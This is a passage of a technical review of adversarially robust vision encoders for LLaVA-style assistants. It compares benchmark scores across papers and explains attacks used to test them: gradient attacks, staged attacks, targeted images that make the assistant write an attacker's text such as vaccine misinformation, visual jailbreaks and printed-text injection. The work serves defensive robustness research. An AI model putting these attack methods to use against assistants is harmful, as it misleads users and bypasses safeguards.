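Wang and colleagues say that their models become robust at "little-to-no cost" on clean data. On the question-answering tasks above, ΔLLaVA even beats ordinary LLaVA. However, the ordinary LLaVA in that comparison has an encoder listed as the 224-pixel version, while ΔCLIP takes 336-pixel images. A separate set of clean tests uses the 336-pixel version of OpenAI's encoder, which makes for a fairer comparison:

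| Benchmark | LLaVA, OpenAI CLIP | LLaVA, FARE⁴ | ΔLLaVA | Δ²LLaVA⁴ | Δ²LLaVA⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 76.6 | 67.8 | 75.9 | 74.1 | 69.4 |
| GQA (reasoning about scenes) | 62.0 | 56.1 | 61.8 | 59.8 | 57.1 |
| VizWiz (questions from visually impaired people) | 54.1 | 55.4 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 53.8 |
| ScienceQA (questions with images) | 69.6 | 67.6 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| TextVQA | 46.1 | 27.1 | 45.1 | 44.5 | 38.9 |
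| MME (perception, out of 2,000) | 1511.3 | 1292.8 | 1441.5 | 1399.0 | 1325.5 |
| POPE (hallucination, higher is better) | 85.9 | 77.8 | 84.8 | 84.2 | 83.0 |

At equal resolution, ΔLLaVA loses its advantage over ordinary LLaVA on VQAv2 and TextVQA and scores about one point lower. Resolution seems to matter less for captions. Malik and colleagues measured 121.3 on COCO for ordinary LLaVA at 336 pixels, almost the same as the 121.7 in Wang and colleagues' comparison. ΔLLaVA's 120.1 is therefore close to ordinary LLaVA's score.

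The claim of little or no loss in clean performance is fair for ΔLLaVA, apart from a drop of about 5% on MME. Δ²LLaVA⁴ has modest losses of five points on COCO captions, about two points on most of the question-answering tests and 7% on MME. The claim does not hold for Δ²LLaVA⁸, the version that resists strong attacks best. This model loses 13 points on each captioning dataset and seven on both VQAv2 and TextVQA, and its clean scores on COCO, VQAv2, GQA and MME are closer to FARE⁴'s than to ordinary LLaVA's.

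The robust models do much better on hallucination. POPE tests whether a model can tell if an object is in the picture, and its F1 score penalizes both invented and overlooked objects. Even Δ²LLaVA⁸ scores 83.0, compared with 77.8 for FARE⁴. Wang and colleagues suspected that the 224-pixel images explained some of FARE⁴'s mistakes, such as missing two traffic lights. But when Malik and colleagues retrained FARE⁴ at 336 pixels, it scored 77.1, so higher resolution doesn't appear to solve the problem.

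### A test by another group

In June 2026, Malik and colleagues published the closest thing to an independent test of this approach. They built LLaVA-1.5 assistants around several robust encoders and then tried adversarial instruction tuning. The best of these encoders, AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H, had been trained on attacked image-text pairs from the web. Both come from the same line of work as ΔCLIP, so only the tuning and evaluation were independent.

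They first wanted to predict, with little compute, which encoders would suit LLaVA. For each encoder, they trained a linear map from its vectors to those of the original CLIP and measured zero-shot accuracy under a weak attack. Classifiers trained only on attacked ImageNet pictures did poorly. Encoders first trained on web data did much better and were also more robust inside LLaVA.

The table gives average scores on two captioning and four question-answering datasets, first on clean images and then under a strong series of attacks at 8/255.

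| Vision encoder | Adversarial training data | Captions (CIDEr) | Questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, L/14 | none | 100.3 / 1.1 | 54.6 / 0.0 |
| FARE⁴, L/14 | ImageNet | 87.6 / 13.0 | 48.5 / 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16 classifier | ImageNet | 54.3 / 7.3 | 36.6 / 10.1 |
| AdvXL-H | web, then ImageNet | 82.9 / 32.9 | 44.6 / 21.3 |
| AdvXL-G | web, then ImageNet | 85.7 / 34.4 | 45.8 / 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, L/14 | web | 96.1 / 41.6 | 51.9 / 25.9 |
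| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial tuning | web, then LLaVA data | 92.1 / 43.5 | 49.4 / 30.2 |

FARE⁴ and AdvXLCLIP-L are the same size, and Malik and colleagues retrained FARE⁴ to match AdvXLCLIP-L's resolution. AdvXLCLIP-L, which was trained on web data, still led by 28.5 points at captioning attacked images and by almost 12 at answering questions about them. ΔCLIP's larger encoder and larger images therefore can't be the main reason for its lead over FARE⁴.

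The results also support the explanation that training on ImageNet narrows what an encoder can do. Malik and colleagues describe AdvXLCLIP-H as AdvXL-H without the final ImageNet fine-tuning. AdvXLCLIP-H's two captioning scores average 100.0 on clean images and 44.2 under attack, compared with 82.9 and 32.9 for AdvXL-H. The difference is greater on clean TextVQA questions, where AdvXLCLIP-H scores 42.3% and AdvXL-H scores 21.0%. ImageNet's labels name objects, so training on them does little to make an encoder preserve writing.

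Malik and colleagues conclude that scale is not enough without text, but their evidence for this is weaker. The only image-only encoder they built into an assistant, the ViT-B/16 classifier, was also smaller and had far less training data, so the experiment can't separate the effects of text and scale.

FARE⁴ may again have been at a disadvantage because it was added to a LLaVA that had already been trained. Malik and colleagues call it a "plug-and-play" baseline, and the code page for their earlier project, *Robust LLaVA*, describes it as an encoder that goes into LLaVA without further training. But retraining LLaVA is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the ViT-B/16 classifier had a LLaVA trained around it and still did worse than FARE⁴.

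### What tuning added in the second study

Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, from the same group, had argued in *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) that adversarial training of the whole assistant was prohibitively expensive and harmed visual reasoning, so they relied on robust encoders alone. The 2026 results are more favourable to such training. Tuning with PGD-3 at 4/255 raised CIDEr by 1.9 points and question-answering accuracy by 4.3 points under the strong attack at 8/255, but lowered them by 4.0 and 2.4 points on clean images.

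As in Wang and colleagues' tests, tuning helped question answering more than captioning on average, and the gains depended on the strength of the attack. Against a simpler attack at 4/255, tuning made almost no difference, with average caption scores of 81.5 before and 81.2 after. An operator who expects only weak attacks would lose performance on clean images and gain little robustness.

Malik and colleagues also looked for settings that needed less compute. Attacking the images in both stages of LLaVA's training gave 42.0 on captions and 30.7% on questions, about the same as attacking them in the second stage alone (43.5 and 30.2%). The warning in Wang and colleagues' code against using connecting networks trained on clean images may therefore be too cautious. Five PGD steps were no better than three. A single step, which takes roughly half the compute of three, gave 42.1 on captions and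 27.3% on questions.

### Two ways it goes wrong

Adversarial tuning fails when the assistant has an ordinary CLIP encoder. Wang and colleagues tried it and got "a completely crashed model", but published no scores. When Malik and colleagues tried it, the average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and question-answering accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Both scores were zero under the strong attack. They had kept the encoder frozen, so the attack could still replace the picture's vectors with misleading ones. Using such vectors does little to improve a language model's answers during training, so the model may learn to rely on the question alone.

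The other problem is updating a robust encoder during tuning. When Malik and colleagues did this, the caption score under the strong attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1, below the 41.6 they got without any adversarial tuning. Clean scores rose slightly. They concluded that tuning should change only the language model and the connecting network, so the encoder keeps what it learned in pretraining.

Wang and colleagues updated their encoder, yet Δ²LLaVA⁴ was still more robust than ΔLLaVA. Their low learning rate for the encoder may have limited the damage, or their attacks may not have been strong enough to expose it. In Malik and colleagues' study, COCO scores under the simpler attack at 4/255 were almost the same with a frozen encoder (102.5) as with an updated one (101.8). Wang and colleagues did not report a Δ²LLaVA with a frozen encoder, so their models might have been even more robust if they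 had frozen ΔCLIP.

### AdPO, a cheaper alternative

Liu, Gui and colleagues (*AdPO*, 2025) use a language model to train the encoder but leave the language model itself unchanged. To save compute, they train with a small assistant whose language model has 450 million parameters, then move the trained encoder into the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. They estimate that this takes about as much compute as earlier fine-tuning methods such as FARE.

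AdPO adapts direct preference optimization, a method for training language models to favour one answer over another. The small assistant describes a clean and an attacked version of each ImageNet picture. Training makes the first description more likely for the clean version and the second less likely for the attacked version. Liu and colleagues found that this preserved clean performance but improved robustness only slightly, so they added a loss that trains the assistant to give the first description for the attacked version too.

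That added loss is close to the one used for Δ²LLaVA, and AdPO's training starts from ordinary CLIP and doesn't collapse. A robust encoder may therefore not be strictly necessary for training on attacked images through a language model, although Malik and colleagues maintain that it is. In AdPO the language model can't learn to ignore the picture, so only changes to the encoder can reduce the loss.

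The resulting encoder is still much less robust than one pretrained on attacked web data. In Malik and colleagues' comparison on COCO and VQAv2, AdPO did better than FARE⁴ on both clean and attacked images, but under strong attacks both did far worse than the assistant built on AdvXLCLIP-L.

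## Testing the models against attackers who know them

A weak attack can make a fragile model look robust. A convincing test therefore needs an adaptive attack, which is designed to beat a particular defence using knowledge of how it works.

### Hidden gradients

PGD works only if the gradient points towards harmful changes, and a defence can spoil the gradient without making the model more robust. For example, a system might compress every picture as a JPEG before classifying it. Compression rounds numbers, and a tiny change to the picture usually doesn't change the rounded values, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. The harmful changes still exist, but the attacker needs another way to find them.

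Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on spoiled gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and the other one partly. If a defence applies a rounding step $g$ before a classifier with loss $L$, the attacker can run $g$ as usual but compute the gradient as if $g$ had returned the picture unchanged:

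$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z L(z)\,\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

This works because a compressed picture is nearly the same as the original. If the defence changes the picture at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random versions. Designers often miss such attacks on their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks.

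Malik and colleagues found a similar problem with LLaVA. Adding random noise to each picture raised an undefended assistant's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of hardened models. The improvement held against an attack that averaged over several noisy copies, but they report that it does not hold against an attacker who fully knows the defence.

ΔCLIP and Δ²LLaVA are ordinary networks with weights trained on adversarial images. They have no added filter, detector or random step, so a white-box attacker can compute gradients through the entire system, and a gradient attack tests the defence directly.

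Such a test can still miss harmful images if it takes too few steps, follows an unsuitable loss or gets stuck. Training on very short attacks can add to the problem, because the resulting model sometimes misdirects those attacks without being robust to longer ones. ΔCLIP was trained against attacks of two to four steps.

### The attacks on ΔCLIP

For the classification tests, Wang and colleagues attacked the models with APGD, a version of PGD that starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls. They ran 100 steps with each of two losses. They used 1,000 images per dataset, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is small compared with ΔCLIP's lead.

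The first loss was cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right category. Its gradient shrinks as that probability approaches one. If the probability is extremely close to one, the computer may round the gradient to zero, and the attack stops even though a harmful change to the image exists.

The second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), avoids this. If $z_i$ is the model's score for category $i$ and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are its highest and third-highest scores, the basic form is

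$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The loss becomes positive when a wrong category scores higher than the right one. Multiplying every score by ten makes the model far more confident but leaves the ratio unchanged, so confidence alone can't stall the attack.

Both attacks belong to AutoAttack, a standard set of four that Croce and Hein published in 2020. Wang and colleagues left out the other two, FAB and Square Attack, as Schlarmann and colleagues had done. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the picture at random and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to a mistake. If Square Attack succeeds where gradient attacks fail, the gradients are probably misleading.

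The published results therefore lack one standard check for hidden gradients. The check would probably not have changed the ranking, because the last two attacks usually find few additional failures in adversarially trained classifiers, and ΔCLIP leads TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴ by about 30 points on average.

### The staged attack on LLaVA

Attacking LLaVA is slower because each step runs a language model with seven billion parameters. Wang and colleagues used a procedure from Schlarmann and colleagues that uses most of its computation on the images that are hardest to attack successfully.

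For captioning, each picture has five human captions. The procedure first runs APGD for 100 steps against one of them, using 16-bit numbers to save time. If the model's caption for the altered picture has a CIDEr score below 10 on COCO or 2 on Flickr30k, the picture counts as broken and the attack stops. Otherwise, the procedure repeats with the next human caption. If all five attacks fail, a final attack uses more precise 32-bit numbers and starts from the most damaging change found so far.

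For question answering, the procedure attacks the five most common human answers in turn and stops only when the accuracy on that question reaches zero. It then tries to make the model answer "Maybe", and on VQAv2 also "Word", because both answers are almost certain to be wrong.

Schlarmann and colleagues compared this staged attack with an older one that used 32-bit numbers throughout. On 200 COCO pictures at radius 4/255, the older attack lowered the score of OpenFlamingo with the FARE⁴ encoder to 55.6, while the staged attack lowered it to 21.7. The staged attack was also faster, averaging 40 minutes per test instead of about five hours.

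A single attack can make an undefended model look partly robust. When Malik and colleagues ran APGD at 8/255 against only one correct answer per question, ordinary LLaVA kept 26.3% accuracy on VQAv2, but it scored 0% under the staged attack. They also retested an earlier proposal to warn the assistant in its prompt that the picture may have been manipulated. This had looked promising under a single attack, but it barely helped an undefended model under the staged one.

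Even the staged attack lowers the score only indirectly, by making the human captions less probable. The model may then produce another good description of the same scene. An attack that pushed the encoder's output away from its original value, or searched for clearly wrong captions, might do more damage, but Wang and colleagues did not report one.

### Making LLaVA write the attacker's text

Wang and colleagues also tested whether attackers could make LLaVA write a chosen text. They used six target texts from Schlarmann and colleagues: a command to send an email, a false claim about vaccines with a link, an insult, a warning to sell stocks, a bare link, and a sentence about a person suffering side effects after vaccination. They attacked ten COCO pictures for each text, which made 60 attempts per model and radius, and ran 5,000 APGD steps per attempt. A person then judged whether each attack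 had succeeded.

Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, followed by the CIDEr score of the model's captions on the attacked pictures.

| Assistant | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, OpenAI CLIP | 100% / 0.7 | 100% / 0.7 | 100% / 0.7 |
| LLaVA, TeCoA⁴ | 0% / 65.2 | 0% / 54.5 | 26.7% / 21.9 |
| LLaVA, FARE⁴ | 0% / 80.4 | 1.7% / 57.9 | 65.0% / 8.0 |
| ΔLLaVA | 0% / 121.1 | 1.7% / 103.5 | 55.0% / 18.3 |
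| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 0% / 113.3 | 0% / 91.3 | 20.0% / 41.2 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 0% / 107.8 | 0% / 94.5 | 3.3% / 37.0 |

At 4/255 no attack succeeds against any of the hardened models, so the success rate can't distinguish them. Wang and colleagues also measured caption quality with CIDEr, because a model that described every picture as "a man on a street" would never write the attacker's text but would be useless. TeCoA⁴'s captions scored little more than half as much as ΔLLaVA's, and they suspect that TeCoA⁴ resists these attacks partly by relying less on the picture.

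At 16/255, the new encoder alone gave little protection. ΔLLaVA wrote the target text in 55% of attempts, not far below FARE⁴'s 65%. Adversarial tuning reduced the rate to 20% in Δ²LLaVA⁴ and 3.3% in Δ²LLaVA⁸. In the captioning tests at smaller radii, by contrast, the encoder provided most of the improvement. Δ²LLaVA⁸'s captions still scored only 37.0, about a third of their score at 4/255, so the attack ruined many descriptions without producing the target text.

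The success rates are imprecise. A rate of 3.3% means two successes in 60, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 11.5%. Even zero successes in 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. The paper's detailed results are also inconsistent. One table lists no successes for the insult against Δ²LLaVA⁸, while another lists 10%, which would bring the total to three successes, or 5%, with an interval of 1% to 14%. With either count, Δ²LLaVA⁸ resisted the attacks much better than FARE⁴ and TeCoA⁴. However, the difference between Δ²LLaVA⁴ and TeCoA⁴ is only 12 successes against 16, which could easily be chance.

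The true uncertainty is larger because the result depends heavily on the text. ΔLLaVA wrote the stock warning for all ten pictures but never the email command. The sentence about vaccination side effects worked best against Δ²LLaVA⁸, perhaps because it reads like an ordinary caption. Six texts are too few to say how the models would handle other sentences an attacker might choose.

An attack's success also depends on how many steps it runs. Schlarmann and colleagues used 10,000 steps, twice as many as Wang and colleagues. When Schlarmann's group cut the number to 500, its success rate against undefended LLaVA at 2/255 dropped from 100% to 59.3%. Attacks on hardened models may need even more steps than attacks on undefended ones, and Wang and colleagues did not report whether more steps would have raised their success rates.

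Results from Malik and colleagues give some reason for concern. They ran 10,000-step attacks at 8/255 with three target texts, two of them from the same list, and the attacks on FARE⁴ largely succeeded. Wang and colleagues had recorded one success in 60 at that radius. The extra steps may not fully explain the difference, because Malik and colleagues had retrained FARE⁴ for larger pictures, which give the attacker more pixels to change. Their own hardened assistant, built on AdvXLCLIP-L, resisted the same long attacks.

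### Target words in the altered pictures

At 16/255, parts of the target text become visible in the images made to attack Δ²LLaVA, even though the attack contains no instruction to draw letters. In one example, the target text is a warning to sell stocks, and pieces of it appear in the image.

Wang and colleagues compare this with earlier work in which attacks on adversarially trained classifiers began to change what a picture showed. A fragile encoder responds to faint patterns that mean nothing to a person, so an attacker can fool it without visibly changing the scene. After training removes that weakness, writing the attacker's chosen words into the picture may be one of the easiest ways to make the model repeat them.

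The visible words are also modest evidence against hidden gradients, because misleading gradients would be unlikely to produce legible pieces of the attacker's target sentence. The attacks also do more damage at larger radii, as working attacks should. A stricter check would increase the radius until the attack always succeeds, but the published tests stop at 16/255.

Users can notice visible changes more easily, but these changes also suggest an attack that needs no gradients, in which someone prints a message on a sign or a sheet of paper and photographs it. A model that reads text in pictures may repeat or follow the message, and training on small pixel changes does not teach it to ignore written words. Wang and colleagues suggest training LLaVA on pictures that contain such text but leave this for future work.

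### Attacks missing from the original tests

Wang and colleagues reported no attack designed for their defence. They also did not test black-box attacks, stickers or patches that can change a small area of the image by any amount, text deliberately added to the image, or jailbreaks, which use a picture to make the assistant comply with harmful requests. They leave attacks through text and models not based on CLIP to later research.

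Malik and colleagues ran some tests of this kind on LLaVA assistants built on AdvXLCLIP-L, a model closely related to ΔCLIP. They did not test ΔCLIP or Δ²LLaVA, so their results are only indirect evidence about those models.

Double Visual Defense first tried two other kinds of attack at 8/255. One was C&W, which uses a different loss from APGD, and the other was a variant that makes smoother changes. The adversarially tuned assistant did about as well against these as against APGD. But both attacks rely on gradients, so the results do little to rule out misleading gradients.

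Malik and colleagues filled part of that gap with a black-box test. They made pictures that fooled five other vision models at once, at 16/255, and asked each assistant to describe them. GPT-4 judged whether each description named the main object. On 100 pictures, the assistants built on AdvXLCLIP encoders were 10 to 12 points more accurate than the nearest hardened competitor.

A model may also have hidden gradients if it does worse on images made to attack a different model than on images made to attack it directly. AdvXL-H, another relative of ΔCLIP, passed this check. Its COCO score fell to 44.1 on images made against it at 8/255, but only to 93.1 on images made against the similar AdvXL-G.

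In the jailbreak test, the attacker altered a picture to make toxic answers more likely and combined it with about 1,200 prompts. An automatic classifier counted the toxic answers:

| Encoder in LLaVA | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE⁴ | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial tuning | 196 | 252 | 261 |

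AdvXLCLIP-L kept its advantage at radii far beyond those used in training, where the changes are easy to see. Adversarial tuning reduced the counts slightly further. But the attack was probably weaker than it could have been, because the count for ordinary CLIP fell from 573 at 16/255 to 503 at 64/255. Any picture allowed at the smaller radius is also allowed at the larger one, so a perfect attack would do at least as well there.

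The table also has no results for unaltered pictures, so it can't show how many toxic answers the attack caused. In a smaller test by Schlarmann and colleagues, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 12 of 40 prompts with unaltered pictures when it used ordinary CLIP, and to 13 when it used FARE⁴. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 16/255, the counts rose to 24 and 15. A robust encoder can therefore limit how many more harmful answers a manipulated picture causes, but it doesn't make the language model refuse harmful requests. Schlarmann and colleagues called their test preliminary and warned that it might overestimate robustness.

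Attackers can also make changes that fall outside any small perturbation radius. Malik and colleagues applied ordinary image distortions at five levels of severity and measured how much the COCO score fell from the mildest to the strongest. With reduced contrast, AdvXLCLIP-L's score fell by 95%, compared with 31% for ordinary CLIP. With fog, it fell by 61%, compared with 14%. The hardened encoder was more fragile under both distortions, and an attacker would need only basic photo-editing software to stop it from describing a picture.

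Installing a hardened encoder alongside an ordinary one doesn't help either, because the attacker can attack through the weaker one. At 8/255, an assistant with AdvXL-G alone scored 75.6 on COCO under a single attack, but one with both AdvXL-G and ordinary CLIP scored 10.9.

### Why scores from different papers don't match

All three groups tested FARE⁴ in LLaVA on COCO captions, but their scores differ widely:

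| Test of FARE⁴ | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues, staged attack | 102.4 | 40.9 | not reported |
| Wang and colleagues, staged attack | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 |
| Malik and colleagues, single attack | 108.7 | 67.2 | 48.6 |
| Malik and colleagues, staged attack | 108.7 | not reported | 17.9 |
| Malik and colleagues, staged attack, LLaVA fine-tuned with FARE⁴ | 117.3 | 35.1 | 18.0 |

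The choice of attack makes the largest difference. In Malik and colleagues' tests at 8/255, the same model scored 48.6 under a single attack and 17.9 under the staged one. Wang and colleagues also used the staged attack but reported a score of 30.4. Each group drew its own 500 pictures, and Malik and colleagues had retrained the encoder for larger images.

The choice of pictures can't explain all the differences in scores. Wang and colleagues measured clean performance on all available pictures, as did Schlarmann and colleagues, but their scores differ by more than four points. Some other part of the set-up must also have differed, such as the version of LLaVA or the prompt.

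The last row of the table shows that fine-tuning LLaVA with FARE⁴ raised the clean score by almost nine points but left the score at 8/255 almost unchanged. The lack of such retraining in the earlier comparisons therefore probably explains little of FARE⁴'s weakness under strong attacks.

These differences make it impossible to rank ΔCLIP against AdvXLCLIP-L from the published scores. On COCO at 8/255, ΔLLaVA scored 76.4 in Wang and colleagues' test, and LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L scored 53.1 in Malik and colleagues'. ΔLLaVA's score was higher, but it was 2.5 times the FARE⁴ score from the same test, while the score for LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L was 3.0 times the FARE⁴ score from its test. Ranking the two models would require testing both on the same pictures with the same attack.
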